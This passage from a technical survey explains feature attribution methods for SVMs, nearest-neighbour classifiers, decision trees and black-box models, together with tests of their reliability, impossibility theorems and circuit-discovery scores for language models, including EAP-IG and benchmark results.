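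Ten steps are fewer than usual, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers rescaled the data so that the median distance between two examples is 1, so a line from the average to a typical input is about 0.7 long and each step covers about 0.07. Even at γ = 10, the bumps are several times wider than a step.

The test somewhat favours LRP because it counts only changes of label. LRP explained g, which was built to describe the boundary between the labels, while Integrated Gradients explained f, whose value can change a lot without changing the label.

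A further experiment supports rewriting f as g. Applying gradient times input to g instead of f improved the results on every dataset, and switching to LRP improved them again. Neither experiment includes Integrated Gradients on g, which would be a simple way to combine a smooth path with a function that has no bumps.

Bley and colleagues also used LRP to study what SVMs learn about the quality of 4,894 white wines. An SVM with a very low γ learned nearly linear relationships between the chemical measurements and quality. One with a higher γ predicted the best quality at a moderate amount of sugar, except in wines with a lot of chloride, where more sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality. The researchers suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier.

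### K-nearest neighbours

The same study tested k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the k training examples closest to an input and return the majority class among them. It reports no results for Integrated Gradients or the other gradient methods on these classifiers. The score is the number of neighbours of class +1 minus the number of class −1, a whole number that stays constant until a change in the set of neighbours makes it jump. Using the score instead of the predicted label therefore doesn't provide a useful gradient, although it does for an SVM.

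Going back to the distances does help. With k = 3, class +1 wins exactly when the second-closest example of class +1 is closer than the second-closest example of class −1. We can therefore use

g(x) = (squared distance to the second-closest −1) − (squared distance to the second-closest +1)

which is positive for the same inputs and has kinks but no jumps. For any odd k, we use the examples ranked (k + 1)/2 in each class. Integrated Gradients would work on this function, although Bley and colleagues again used LRP.

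LRP beat SHAP and occlusion on nine of the eleven datasets. The difference was largest for the pneumonia images, where LRP scored 0.189, SHAP 0.850 and occlusion 0.880. Bley and colleagues think SHAP and occlusion do worse because changing one feature is often not enough to change the vote.

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, with the same kind of smooth replacement as for SVMs. The classifier separated one species of iris, versicolor, from a class containing two others, setosa and virginica. The gradients showed that it separated setosa from versicolor by its smaller petals and virginica by its larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole class would have hidden this difference.

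## Decision trees and other models without a usable gradient

Votes in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier depend on distances that change smoothly, but a decision tree has no such smooth quantity. It applies yes-or-no tests to single features and returns a fixed number, so its output is piecewise constant and both gradient methods give every feature a score of zero. Tree models still need explaining because they are common. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, cite evidence that boosted trees tend to outperform neural networks on larger or irregular tables of data. Several other methods can explain tree models, and some also work for models whose internals we cannot see.

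### A tree with two splits

Suppose a lender's tree scores applicants as follows, with money in thousands of dollars:

- Income of 40 or less: 0
- Income above 40 and savings of 10 or less: 4
- Income above 40 and savings above 10: 10

The baseline is an applicant with an income of 20 and no savings, who scores 0. We want to explain why an applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 15 scores 10. On the line between them, income passes 40 halfway along and savings pass 10 two-thirds of the way along. The output jumps from 0 to 4 at the first point and from 4 to 10 at the second. It is flat everywhere else, so Integrated Gradients returns 0 for both features, although the output rose by 10.

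Combining decision trees still produces a step function. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, and a boosted ensemble adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. With a thousand trees, the many small steps can look like a smooth curve on a plot, but the gradient between them is still zero.

### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Generalized Integrated Gradients keeps the straight path and adds the jumps that the integral leaves out. Merrill and colleagues give each jump to the feature whose threshold the path crosses. In the example, income gets the jump of 4 and savings the jump of 6.

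If the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method uses the model's output in all the regions that meet there. With savings of 20 instead of 15, the path crosses both thresholds halfway along. The output is 0 if neither feature has crossed its threshold, 4 if only income has, 0 if only savings have, and 10 if both have. The method splits the jump from 0 to 10 between the features using Shapley values computed from these four outputs. If income crosses first, it adds 4 and savings then add 6. If savings cross first, they add 0 and income then adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives income 7 and savings 3.

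With savings of 40, savings pass their threshold first, while income is still too low for them to matter. Income then gets the whole jump of 10:

| Applicant's savings | Savings cross at | Income crosses at | Scores for income, savings | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4, 6 | 7, 3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10, 0 | 7, 3 |

All three applicants reach the same leaf, so their Shapley values with the same baseline are identical. Under Generalized Integrated Gradients, the credit given to savings falls to zero as savings rise from 15 to 40, even though higher savings never lower the score. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness for the minimum of two features. Averaging over many baselines reduces the problem, because the order of the crossings then varies.

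Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, describe an efficient way to find the crossings. The search starts at the top of the tree with the whole line. If both ends of the line would take the same branch, the search follows that branch. Otherwise it cuts the line at the threshold and sends each piece down its own branch. It ignores thresholds that the line crosses in parts of the tree it never enters, such as the savings threshold in the last row of the table. At worst, it visits every leaf once. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two ends of the line and sends both pieces down the same branch, so programmers should follow the description in the text.)

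This version skips corners, where the path crosses several thresholds at once. Merrill and colleagues found at most a few corners per thousand crossings in their own studies, but corners are much more common with yes-or-no features. If several such features change between baseline and input and the trees split each of them at 0.5, the path crosses all their thresholds at its midpoint. The method then gives ordinary Shapley values, and it requires evaluating 2ᵏ regions at a corner with k thresholds. Twenty features would require about a million, so Ward and colleagues suggest sampling the regions.

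### Why smoothing does not settle a corner

Replacing each threshold with a steep ramp works as long as the path crosses one threshold at a time. At a corner, the scores depend on the ramps. For the applicant with savings of 20, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Ramps | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income's ends at its threshold, savings' starts at its threshold | 4 | 6 |
| Savings' ends at its threshold, income's starts at its threshold | 10 | 0 |
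| Sigmoids centred on both thresholds | 7 | 3 |

The scores stay the same however steep the ramps become, and all three versions approach the same tree. Centred sigmoids happen to match the Shapley values here, but with three thresholds they can differ. If the output is 1 only when three features have all crossed their thresholds, equally steep sigmoids give each feature its Shapley value of ⅓. Making one sigmoid much steeper than the others gives its feature ¼ and the other two ⅜ each.

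Merrill and colleagues therefore use axioms to choose the division. One requires symmetry between features, and another requires the scores to depend only on the model's values near the path. They conclude that their method is the only correct one under these axioms. Their argument relies on the 2017 claim that Integrated Gradients is the unique path method, which needed correction. It also covers only thresholds on single features, so it doesn't apply to a tree that splits on whether income plus savings exceeds 50. Ward and colleagues, from the same company, write that such uniqueness claims are irrelevant for most applications.

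### Trees combined with other models

The method is most useful when trees are only part of a model. If a model adds a tree's output to a network's output, we can explain each part with its own method and add the scores. This doesn't work if the model multiplies the outputs or combines them with another network.

For example, let the final score be the tree's output times income, divided by 10. For the applicant with savings of 15, it rises from 0 to 60:

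- Between the jumps, the score rises smoothly with income, which gets 16 from the gradient.
- When income passes 40, the tree's output rises by 4, and income gets another 4 × 40 / 10 = 16.
- When savings pass 10, income has reached 46.7, and savings get 6 × 46.7 / 10 = 28.

Income scores 32 and savings score 28, which add up to 60. Integrated Gradients alone would give 16 and 0.

Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a lending-software company later renamed Zest AI, and their paper lists two patent applications on explaining such mixed models. Their interest in loans explains why they focused on these models and gave them a stake in the method's success. Their experiments are mostly sanity checks. In one, they added a third column to a two-feature dataset and trained boosted trees on all three columns. The method gave the added column no credit when it was noise and all the credit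 when it was a copy of the correct answer. This shows that the method works in easy cases, but most reasonable methods would also handle them correctly.

### How Tree SHAP makes Shapley values affordable

Tree SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the usual choice for trees and computes their SHAP values exactly. For a general model with n features, exact Shapley values can require computing the output with each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features present. Tree SHAP avoids this because a tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf, and each term depends only on the features along the path to that leaf.

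The most widely used version fills in absent features from the numbers of training examples that took each branch. Suppose the lender trained the tree on 100 applicants. Sixty had incomes of 40 or less. Of the other 40, 30 had savings of 10 or less and 10 had more. When a feature is absent, the method follows both branches and weights them by these shares. For our applicant the average outputs are

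- neither feature present: 2.2
- only income present: 5.5
- only savings present: 4
- both present: 10

Averaging over the two orders gives income 4.65 and savings 3.15. These add up to 7.8, the difference between the applicant's 10 and the average of 2.2.

With more features, we don't want to list every set. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use the fact that each leaf's term is a product:

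c · ∏ qᵢ, over the features i that are present

Here c is the leaf's value times the share of training examples that reached it. If the input takes feature i's branches on the route to the leaf, qᵢ is 1 divided by the product of those branches' shares. Otherwise qᵢ is 0. For the leaf worth 10, c = 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1. If the input takes both branches to that leaf, income has q = 1/0.4 = 2.5 and savings have q = 1/0.25 = 4. A feature that isn't on the route has q = 1 and drops out.

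If every other feature is present with probability p, the average of such a product is also a product. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

aᵢ = c · (qᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − p + p·qⱼ) dp, over the other features j on the route

For the leaf worth 10, income gets 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 and savings get 3 × 1.75 = 5.25. The leaf worth 4 adds 0.9 to income and subtracts 2.1 from savings, because high savings keep the applicant out of that leaf. The leaf worth 0 adds nothing, so the totals are again 4.65 for income and 3.15 for savings.

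The integrand is a polynomial in p, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly. For a route that involves ten features, evaluating the polynomial at five points replaces summing over the 512 subsets of the other nine. The calculation closely resembles Integrated Gradients. A tree has no usable gradient with respect to income, but its average output has one with respect to the probability that income is present. Li and colleagues built their own algorithm on these gradients.

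### Speed and accuracy in current software

The original Tree SHAP algorithm takes time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight integration points are enough in practice, even for very deep trees, so depth has almost no effect on their method's running time. For 1,000 images and an ensemble of 10,000 trees, the method reduced the time on an ordinary processor from 52 seconds to 5.6. It was faster on all 12 of their test models, though only by 6 per cent on one of the smallest.

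The original algorithm becomes unstable on trees deeper than 32 levels, because it adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. Li and colleagues report that a faster variant, Linear TreeShap, can have errors up to 10¹⁵ times as large as those of their method. Checking that the scores add up correctly catches such errors, since exact Shapley values must pass this check.

XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, switched to the eight-point method in June 2026, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes. Faster algorithms are still appearing. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that its algorithm was 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard SHAP software on five large text-classification ensembles, some with trees 100 levels deep.

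### Two versions of Tree SHAP

The version based on training counts is known as path-dependent Tree SHAP, where "path" means the route through the tree. It can give different scores for two trees that compute the same function. Suppose that, of the 60 applicants with low incomes, 10 had savings above 10. We can rebuild the lender's tree so that it asks about savings first and still returns the same score for every applicant. The training data are the same as well, but the scores change:

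| Version | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income split first | 4.65 | 3.15 |
| Path-dependent, savings split first | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Background data, either tree | 4.50 | 3.30 |

The method in the last row fills in absent features with values from actual applicants, regardless of the tree's branches. Its scores depend only on the function and the background data, so it satisfies implementation invariance. It is safer for auditing a model because a feature that never changes the output gets no credit, even if the tree has a redundant split on it.

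The background version used to be much slower, with a running time proportional to the number of explained examples times the number of background examples. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes an algorithm that reduces this product to a sum by preparing the tree and the background data in advance. For 10,000 applicants and 1,000 background examples, the running time is then proportional to 11,000 instead of 10 million.

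Both versions normally explain the sum of the trees' outputs, which for a boosted classifier is the logit. The probability is a sigmoid of that sum, so it isn't itself a sum of one term per leaf. Merrill and colleagues cite this in favor of their own method, which can explain such transformed scores.

### Methods that need only outputs

If a model is available only through a web service, we may have neither gradients nor thresholds. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) similarly divides current practice into exact algorithms for models with a structure they can exploit, and random sampling or regression for the rest.

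Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the possible orders of the features. Each order of n features takes n + 1 runs of the model. In the lender's tree, income gets 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so the typical error from a single random order is 3. The error falls to 0.3 with 100 orders and 0.03 with 10,000. The changes in each order add up to the full change in output, so we cannot use the sum of the scores to check whether we have drawn enough orders.

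Kernel SHAP draws sets of features instead. For each set, it fills in the absent features from background data, averages the model's outputs, and then fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature. The coefficients are the scores. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page gives the weight of a set with s of the M features as

(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) · s · (M − s) ]

With ten features, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show a single feature's effect most directly. If the regression includes every set, these weights make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

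By default, Seldon's software draws 2M + 2,048 sets, where M is the number of features, and it warns the user if the background data have more than 300 rows. With 30 features and 300 rows, one explanation takes 2,108 × 300 = 632,400 model evaluations. That may be practical for a small model on a laptop but too expensive for a service that charges for each prediction. Seldon recommends methods for specific model types, such as Tree SHAP or Integrated Gradients, whenever they apply, because they are faster and more accurate.

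### Unrealistic mixed inputs

Filling in absent features can create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. When several columns represent one category, such as marital status, it can also create someone who is both married and divorced. Seldon's software lets users group such columns so that they switch together, which also reduces the number of features. Grouping doesn't solve the problem for age and experience, which are separate but related features.

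Ward and colleagues tested how much these inputs can matter. They trained a forest on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, so the two features were strongly correlated. Shapley values and Generalized Integrated Gradients both gave the features nearly equal credit. They then added 200 training points scattered over the whole square and explained the same cluster points, with the original 600 as baselines. Shapley values gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second, while the scores from Generalized Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path, changed relatively little.

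The forest learned from the added points that the features play different roles away from the diagonal. Shapley values use that region because they combine one point's first feature with another point's second, while the straight path mostly stays near the clusters. The larger change in the Shapley values therefore correctly reflects the new forest, but it concerns inputs that the two clusters rarely produce. Ward and colleagues prefer the straight path when there is no other reason to choose between the methods, but they don't claim that either is better in general.

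### Estimating slopes from outputs

We can also estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly and running the model again. T-Explainer, from Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *T-Explainer*, uses the centred difference

[f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by h)] / 2h

Estimating a gradient by central differences takes two model runs per feature, one with the feature raised by a small step h and one with it lowered by h. For a smooth model, the error shrinks with the square of h, so smaller steps help until rounding in the outputs becomes the larger source of error. If a web service returns probabilities with four decimals, each output can be off by 0.00005, and with h = 0.001 the estimated slope can be off by 0.05.

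For a tree, no step size is right. The lender's applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 15 gets these slopes:

| Step h | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The smallest step crosses no threshold, the middle one makes savings the only feature that matters, and the largest makes income more important. T-Explainer searches for a suitable h automatically, starting from the smallest distance between two examples in the data. This makes the choice of h repeatable, but the tree still has no slope to estimate.

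Ortigossa and colleagues nevertheless tested T-Explainer on boosted trees. They measured stability, or how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. Tree SHAP was about three times as stable on average on data with four features, but T-Explainer was about a quarter more stable on data with 20 features. They call this performance remarkable, but stable scores can still be wrong, and they report no test on trees of whether the scores identify the right features. They also say that T-Explainer is not yet fully developed for tree models.

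T-Explainer's scores are slopes at the input, so they measure sensitivity and can be distorted by saturation. For a smooth model that returns only outputs, it is better to estimate the slopes at points along the path and use them in Integrated Gradients. With ten features and 50 points, this takes 1,000 runs of the model.

### Surrogates, and which model they explain

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate another model. We could train a neural network on a forest's outputs and apply Integrated Gradients to the network, but the scores would explain the network rather than the forest. T-Explainer does something similar for categorical features. It adds small random shifts to the 0-or-1 columns that encode them, retrains a copy of the model on the shifted data and explains the copy. Ortigossa and colleagues acknowledge that the copy can disagree with the original, and they limited the shifts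 to 0.1 to preserve the copy's accuracy.

Close agreement between the outputs isn't enough for gradient methods. Take any model f and the surrogate

g = f + 0.01 · sin(100(x₁ − x₂))

The two functions never differ by more than 0.01. But on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the extra term adds 1 to the slope for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the slope for x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore scores x₁ too high by 1 and x₂ too low by 1. The errors cancel in the sum, so the completeness check doesn't reveal them.

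Shapley values are much less sensitive to this problem. They use only differences between outputs, so an error of at most 0.01 in each output changes a score by at most 0.02. This bound requires the surrogate to be accurate on mixed inputs as well as real ones. If everyone in the data with a high income also has high savings, a surrogate that uses only income can give every real applicant the same output as a model that uses only savings, but its scores will credit income instead of savings.

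In practice, the surrogate is often a tree model. Wettenstein and colleagues cite several projects that train trees to imitate a more complex model and then explain the trees with Tree SHAP. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes newer estimators that fit the surrogate to the model's average outputs for different sets of present features, which are the quantities that Shapley values use.

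### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which parts of the model are accessible:

| Model | Access | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP | Unsuitable baseline |
| SVM or Gaussian process, smooth kernel | Support vectors or training data, and weights | Integrated Gradients on the score; for SVMs, also LRP | Explaining the label by mistake |
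| K-nearest neighbours | Training data | LRP or Integrated Gradients on the difference in distances | Using the vote count |
| Forest or boosted trees | Thresholds and leaf values | Tree SHAP with background data | Unrealistic mixed inputs |
| Trees combined with a network | Both parts | Generalized Integrated Gradients | Skipped corners |
| Any model, up to about 15 features | Outputs only | Exact Shapley values | Unrealistic mixed inputs |
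| Any model, more features | Outputs only | Kernel SHAP, permutation sampling | Too few samples |
| Smooth model, few features | Outputs only | Integrated Gradients with estimated slopes | Wrong step size |

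## How well the scores hold up when tested

If the model is differentiable and the integral is accurate, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the change in the output, but readers may still draw wrong conclusions about the model from them. Researchers have tried to test how reliable such conclusions are for input features and, more recently, for the internal components of language models. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measure different things.

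### No answer key

We can check a classifier's predictions against correct labels, but we rarely have correct attributions to check the scores against. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, describe a common substitute, which is to compare the high-scoring features with those that people consider important. This assumes that people are right about which features matter and that the model relies on the same ones. If the sea gets the highest scores in a photograph of a ship, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may be recognising ships by the water around them.

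The other substitute is to remove the high-scoring features and see how much the output changes. Cui and Fan object that removal destroys relationships between features, which may carry the information the model needs. For example, suppose two features are always equal in the training data and the model is

f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂)²

On real inputs, the second term is zero. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, because the features stay equal along the whole path. But setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 101, so x₂'s score of 0 would count as a serious mistake in a removal test, even though the test measures the model at (1, 0), an input that never occurs.

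### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2019 by retraining. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from all the training and test images, trained new classifiers on the altered images and measured their accuracy. The new classifiers had seen such images in training, so a drop in accuracy had to come from lost information. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did.

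However, retraining changes the model. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original classifier uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first pixel all the credit, but if we remove it and retrain, the new classifier learns to use the second and accuracy stays the same. The test therefore measures which pixels carry information that the others don't, and these may differ from the pixels the original classifier used.

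Filling in removed features more carefully, as Bley and colleagues did in their SVM tests, avoids retraining. But the results still depend on how the features are filled in, so small differences between scoring methods mean little.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test attribution maps without knowing the correct scores. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned.

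Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes the gradient back through the network, kept producing nearly the same map. The plain gradient passed the test. Integrated Gradients had mixed results because its maps often still showed the outline of the object.

Sundararajan and Taly replied the same year that this similarity came from the method used to compare the maps, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the maps from the trained and random networks.

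A picture of four pixels shows how this can happen. The first and last pixels have a brightness of 10, the other two are black, and so is the baseline. Suppose the average slopes are as follows:

| | Average slopes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, 5, −3, −2 | 10, 0, 0, −20 |
| Random network | −2, 4, 1, 1 | −20, 0, 0, 10 |

The two maps have a correlation of −0.89. If we ignore the signs, the correlation is 0.64, since both maps are zero at the black pixels.

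Alexander Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test, since random noise never resembles the map produced before randomisation. They also showed that randomising from the output backwards leaves strong signals from the earlier layers in place, which limits how much even a good explanation should change. The test is therefore more useful for exposing bad methods than for ranking good ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, still warns that gradient-based scores may fail sanity checks.

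### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a task whose important features they know in advance. If they build those features only into the data, the model may solve the task in another way. It is safer to train the model to respond to known features, as in the benchmark that trained models to respond to hidden triggers.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the output of a simple formula such as x₁²x₂ differently, so knowing the model completely does not determine the correct scores. Tests where the relevant features are known in advance can therefore show whether a method separates them from irrelevant ones, but usually not which of two such divisions is more accurate.

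### Small changes to the input

Two almost identical images can get the same prediction but very different attribution maps. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, study attacks that exploit this. The attacker searches the images close to the original for one that keeps the predicted class but changes the attribution map as much as possible. In a medical image, this could move the high scores to an irrelevant region.

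In one test, researchers attacked 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. On most measures, scores from Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient were less stable than those from SmoothGrad and a similar method that averages gradients over uniform noise.

The maps' instability comes from the shape of the model's output. If two images lie on opposite sides of a ridge, the straight lines from the baseline to each can pass through regions with very different slopes, as on either side of the kink in max(x₁, x₂). Wang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the gradient changes by at most the distance moved times the model's greatest curvature. They therefore penalized curvature during training, which made the maps more stable without significantly reducing accuracy.

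SmoothGrad needs no retraining, but Wang and colleagues prove that it equals the plain gradient of a blurred version of the model. Its scores are therefore more stable because they explain that blurred version rather than the original model.

If a model treats two nearly identical images differently, an accurate explanation should change too, and the instability comes from the model rather than from Integrated Gradients. That matters to someone choosing a method, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only one map and can't tell how much it would change if the scan were slightly different.

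### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) examines what a score reveals about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the model reacts to a particular pixel at all. It proves that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, scores from any method that satisfies completeness and linearity cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing. These methods include Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and SHAP.

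A single feature is enough to see why. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. With baseline 0 and input 1:

| Model | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 |
| max(x, ½) | ½ | 1 |
| x − x² | 0 | −1 |

The first two models give x the same score, but raising x increases one output and decreases the other. The first and third models are identical near the input but give x different scores. The last model's output changes with x even though x scores zero.

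The same argument works with more features if the model depends on only one of them, because linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case. We can choose any behaviour for the model near the input, then adjust the model further away to give the score any value.

Suppose a user decides from the score alone whether the output rises or falls near the input. Let p be the probability of a correct answer that the user can guarantee for every rising model, and q the same for every falling model. The theorem states that

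p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves the same limit, with p = q = ½.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline distribution must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave as we choose near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and their slopes can be inferred from the scores.

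The guarantee must hold for every model in the class, so trained networks could still behave better in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. In most cases, each feature could move by up to 10 per cent of its range.

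Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

One part of the experiment put Integrated Gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers predicted the direction of the change by checking whether the score was above a threshold, but a feature below its baseline value can get a negative score even though raising it increases the output. The tables were centred on zero, so many values lay below the zero baseline. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids this problem and generally gave better results. Dividing each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would also correct the sign, but the scores still could not distinguish models that behave differently near the input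 and have the same average slope.

### A narrower question

The strongest defence of these scores is that they divide the change in output between the baseline and the input among the features, and were never meant to predict what happens when an input changes slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves write that completeness is generally "not well-aligned" with questions about behaviour near the input.

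The scores therefore still measure what they are defined to measure, but the theorem rules out a common way of using them. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. Completeness and linearity do not justify that conclusion.

For a small enough change, the plain gradient answers the question about sensitivity. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and we want to know whether it ever changes by ε or more within a distance δ. With n random queries, their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects such a change with a probability of at least

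1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to reach 92 per cent. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a little over 90 per cent.

### Advice that cannot also be stable

People affected by a decision often want to know what they could change to get a better one, which researchers call recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) say an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a sufficiently good result whenever one is within the person's reach, and is robust if it changes continuously with the input. They prove that, for a wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can do both.

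They illustrate recourse with a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Let d be the difference in brightness, and suppose the site accepts a picture if d² is at least 1 and the user can change d by at most 1:

- At d = 0.1, only raising d can work, so the attribution must be positive.
- At d = −0.1, only lowering d can work, so it must be negative.
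- At d = 0, either direction works, so it cannot be zero.

The attribution must therefore jump somewhere. With baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives d², which is continuous but positive on both sides of 0. At d = −0.1, a user following the score would raise d, which cannot produce an accepted picture.

Returning more than one option avoids the conflict, since the website could suggest both a lighter and a darker background. The conflict also doesn't arise for linear models. Using the nearest accepted picture as the explanation does provide recourse, but the advice can change abruptly between similar pictures.

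Correlated features create a different kind of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear. If two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. A ranking can match each model and change with retraining, stay the same and misrepresent one model, or leave the two features unranked.

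### Scoring the parts of a language model

Researchers now use Integrated Gradients inside language models to find circuits, the components and connections that carry out a particular task. In a common task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A second prompt with different names serves as the baseline.

Activation patching measures a connection's importance directly by replacing its signal with the one from a second prompt and seeing how the output changes. It requires a separate run for each connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all these effects together by multiplying each change in signal by a gradient. EAP applies gradient times input to connections, so saturation affects it too.

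EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. One version moves the word embeddings from one prompt to the other, and another moves the activations inside the network. Researchers still use such scores to study new behaviours. For example, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies circuit methods to anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to influence a later estimate.

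The version that moves the embeddings does not generally satisfy completeness for internal components. A component's signal usually follows a curve as the embeddings move along a straight line, but the method multiplies the component's average gradient by the total change in its signal.

Circuits are easier to test than input features. We can keep the circuit and give every other component the value it had on a second prompt. Each of these values is one the model produces, although the combination may still be unusual.

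Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this approach in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measure the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the second prompt, and define a circuit's faithfulness as

(preference with the circuit − preference with no components) / (preference with the full model − preference with no components)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark tests circuits of different sizes and summarises the results with two metrics. CPR is the average faithfulness, so it rewards circuits that exceed the full model, while CMD is the average distance from 1, so it penalises them. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit to check how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. In that test, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

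They found that EAP-IG with moving embeddings did best on average. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on hidden test data for eleven combinations of model and task. Averaging them gives:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.72 | 0.44 |
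| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving embeddings | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Both versions do far better than random scores. EAP-IG with moving embeddings outperforms plain EAP almost entirely in the first column, where exceeding the full model counts as success. On the known circuit, it does slightly worse. Exact patching of one connection at a time reached only 0.28 on that circuit, possibly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it. The method also measures each connection alone, so it can miss connections that can substitute for each other.

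### Newer methods and changing circuits

Several entries in the 2025 competition improved on EAP-IG by building on it. One averaged EAP-IG's scores with those of other methods, and another discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign across samples of prompts.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies a form of saturation inside the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each word gets. The weights must add up to 1, so reducing one increases the others. If another word carries the same information, the output barely changes and the gradient is close to zero. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradient to approximate the effect of changing several weights together, and had the best results on the benchmark at the time.

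*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger improvement. Its method, MAttr, learns a ranking of the components by training on circuits of many sizes. MAttr came first on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, while the next entry scored 1.95. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, its expected scores equal a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, and further training moves them away from it. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to MAttr, because it learns a ranking directly for the chosen task instead of scores that must add up.

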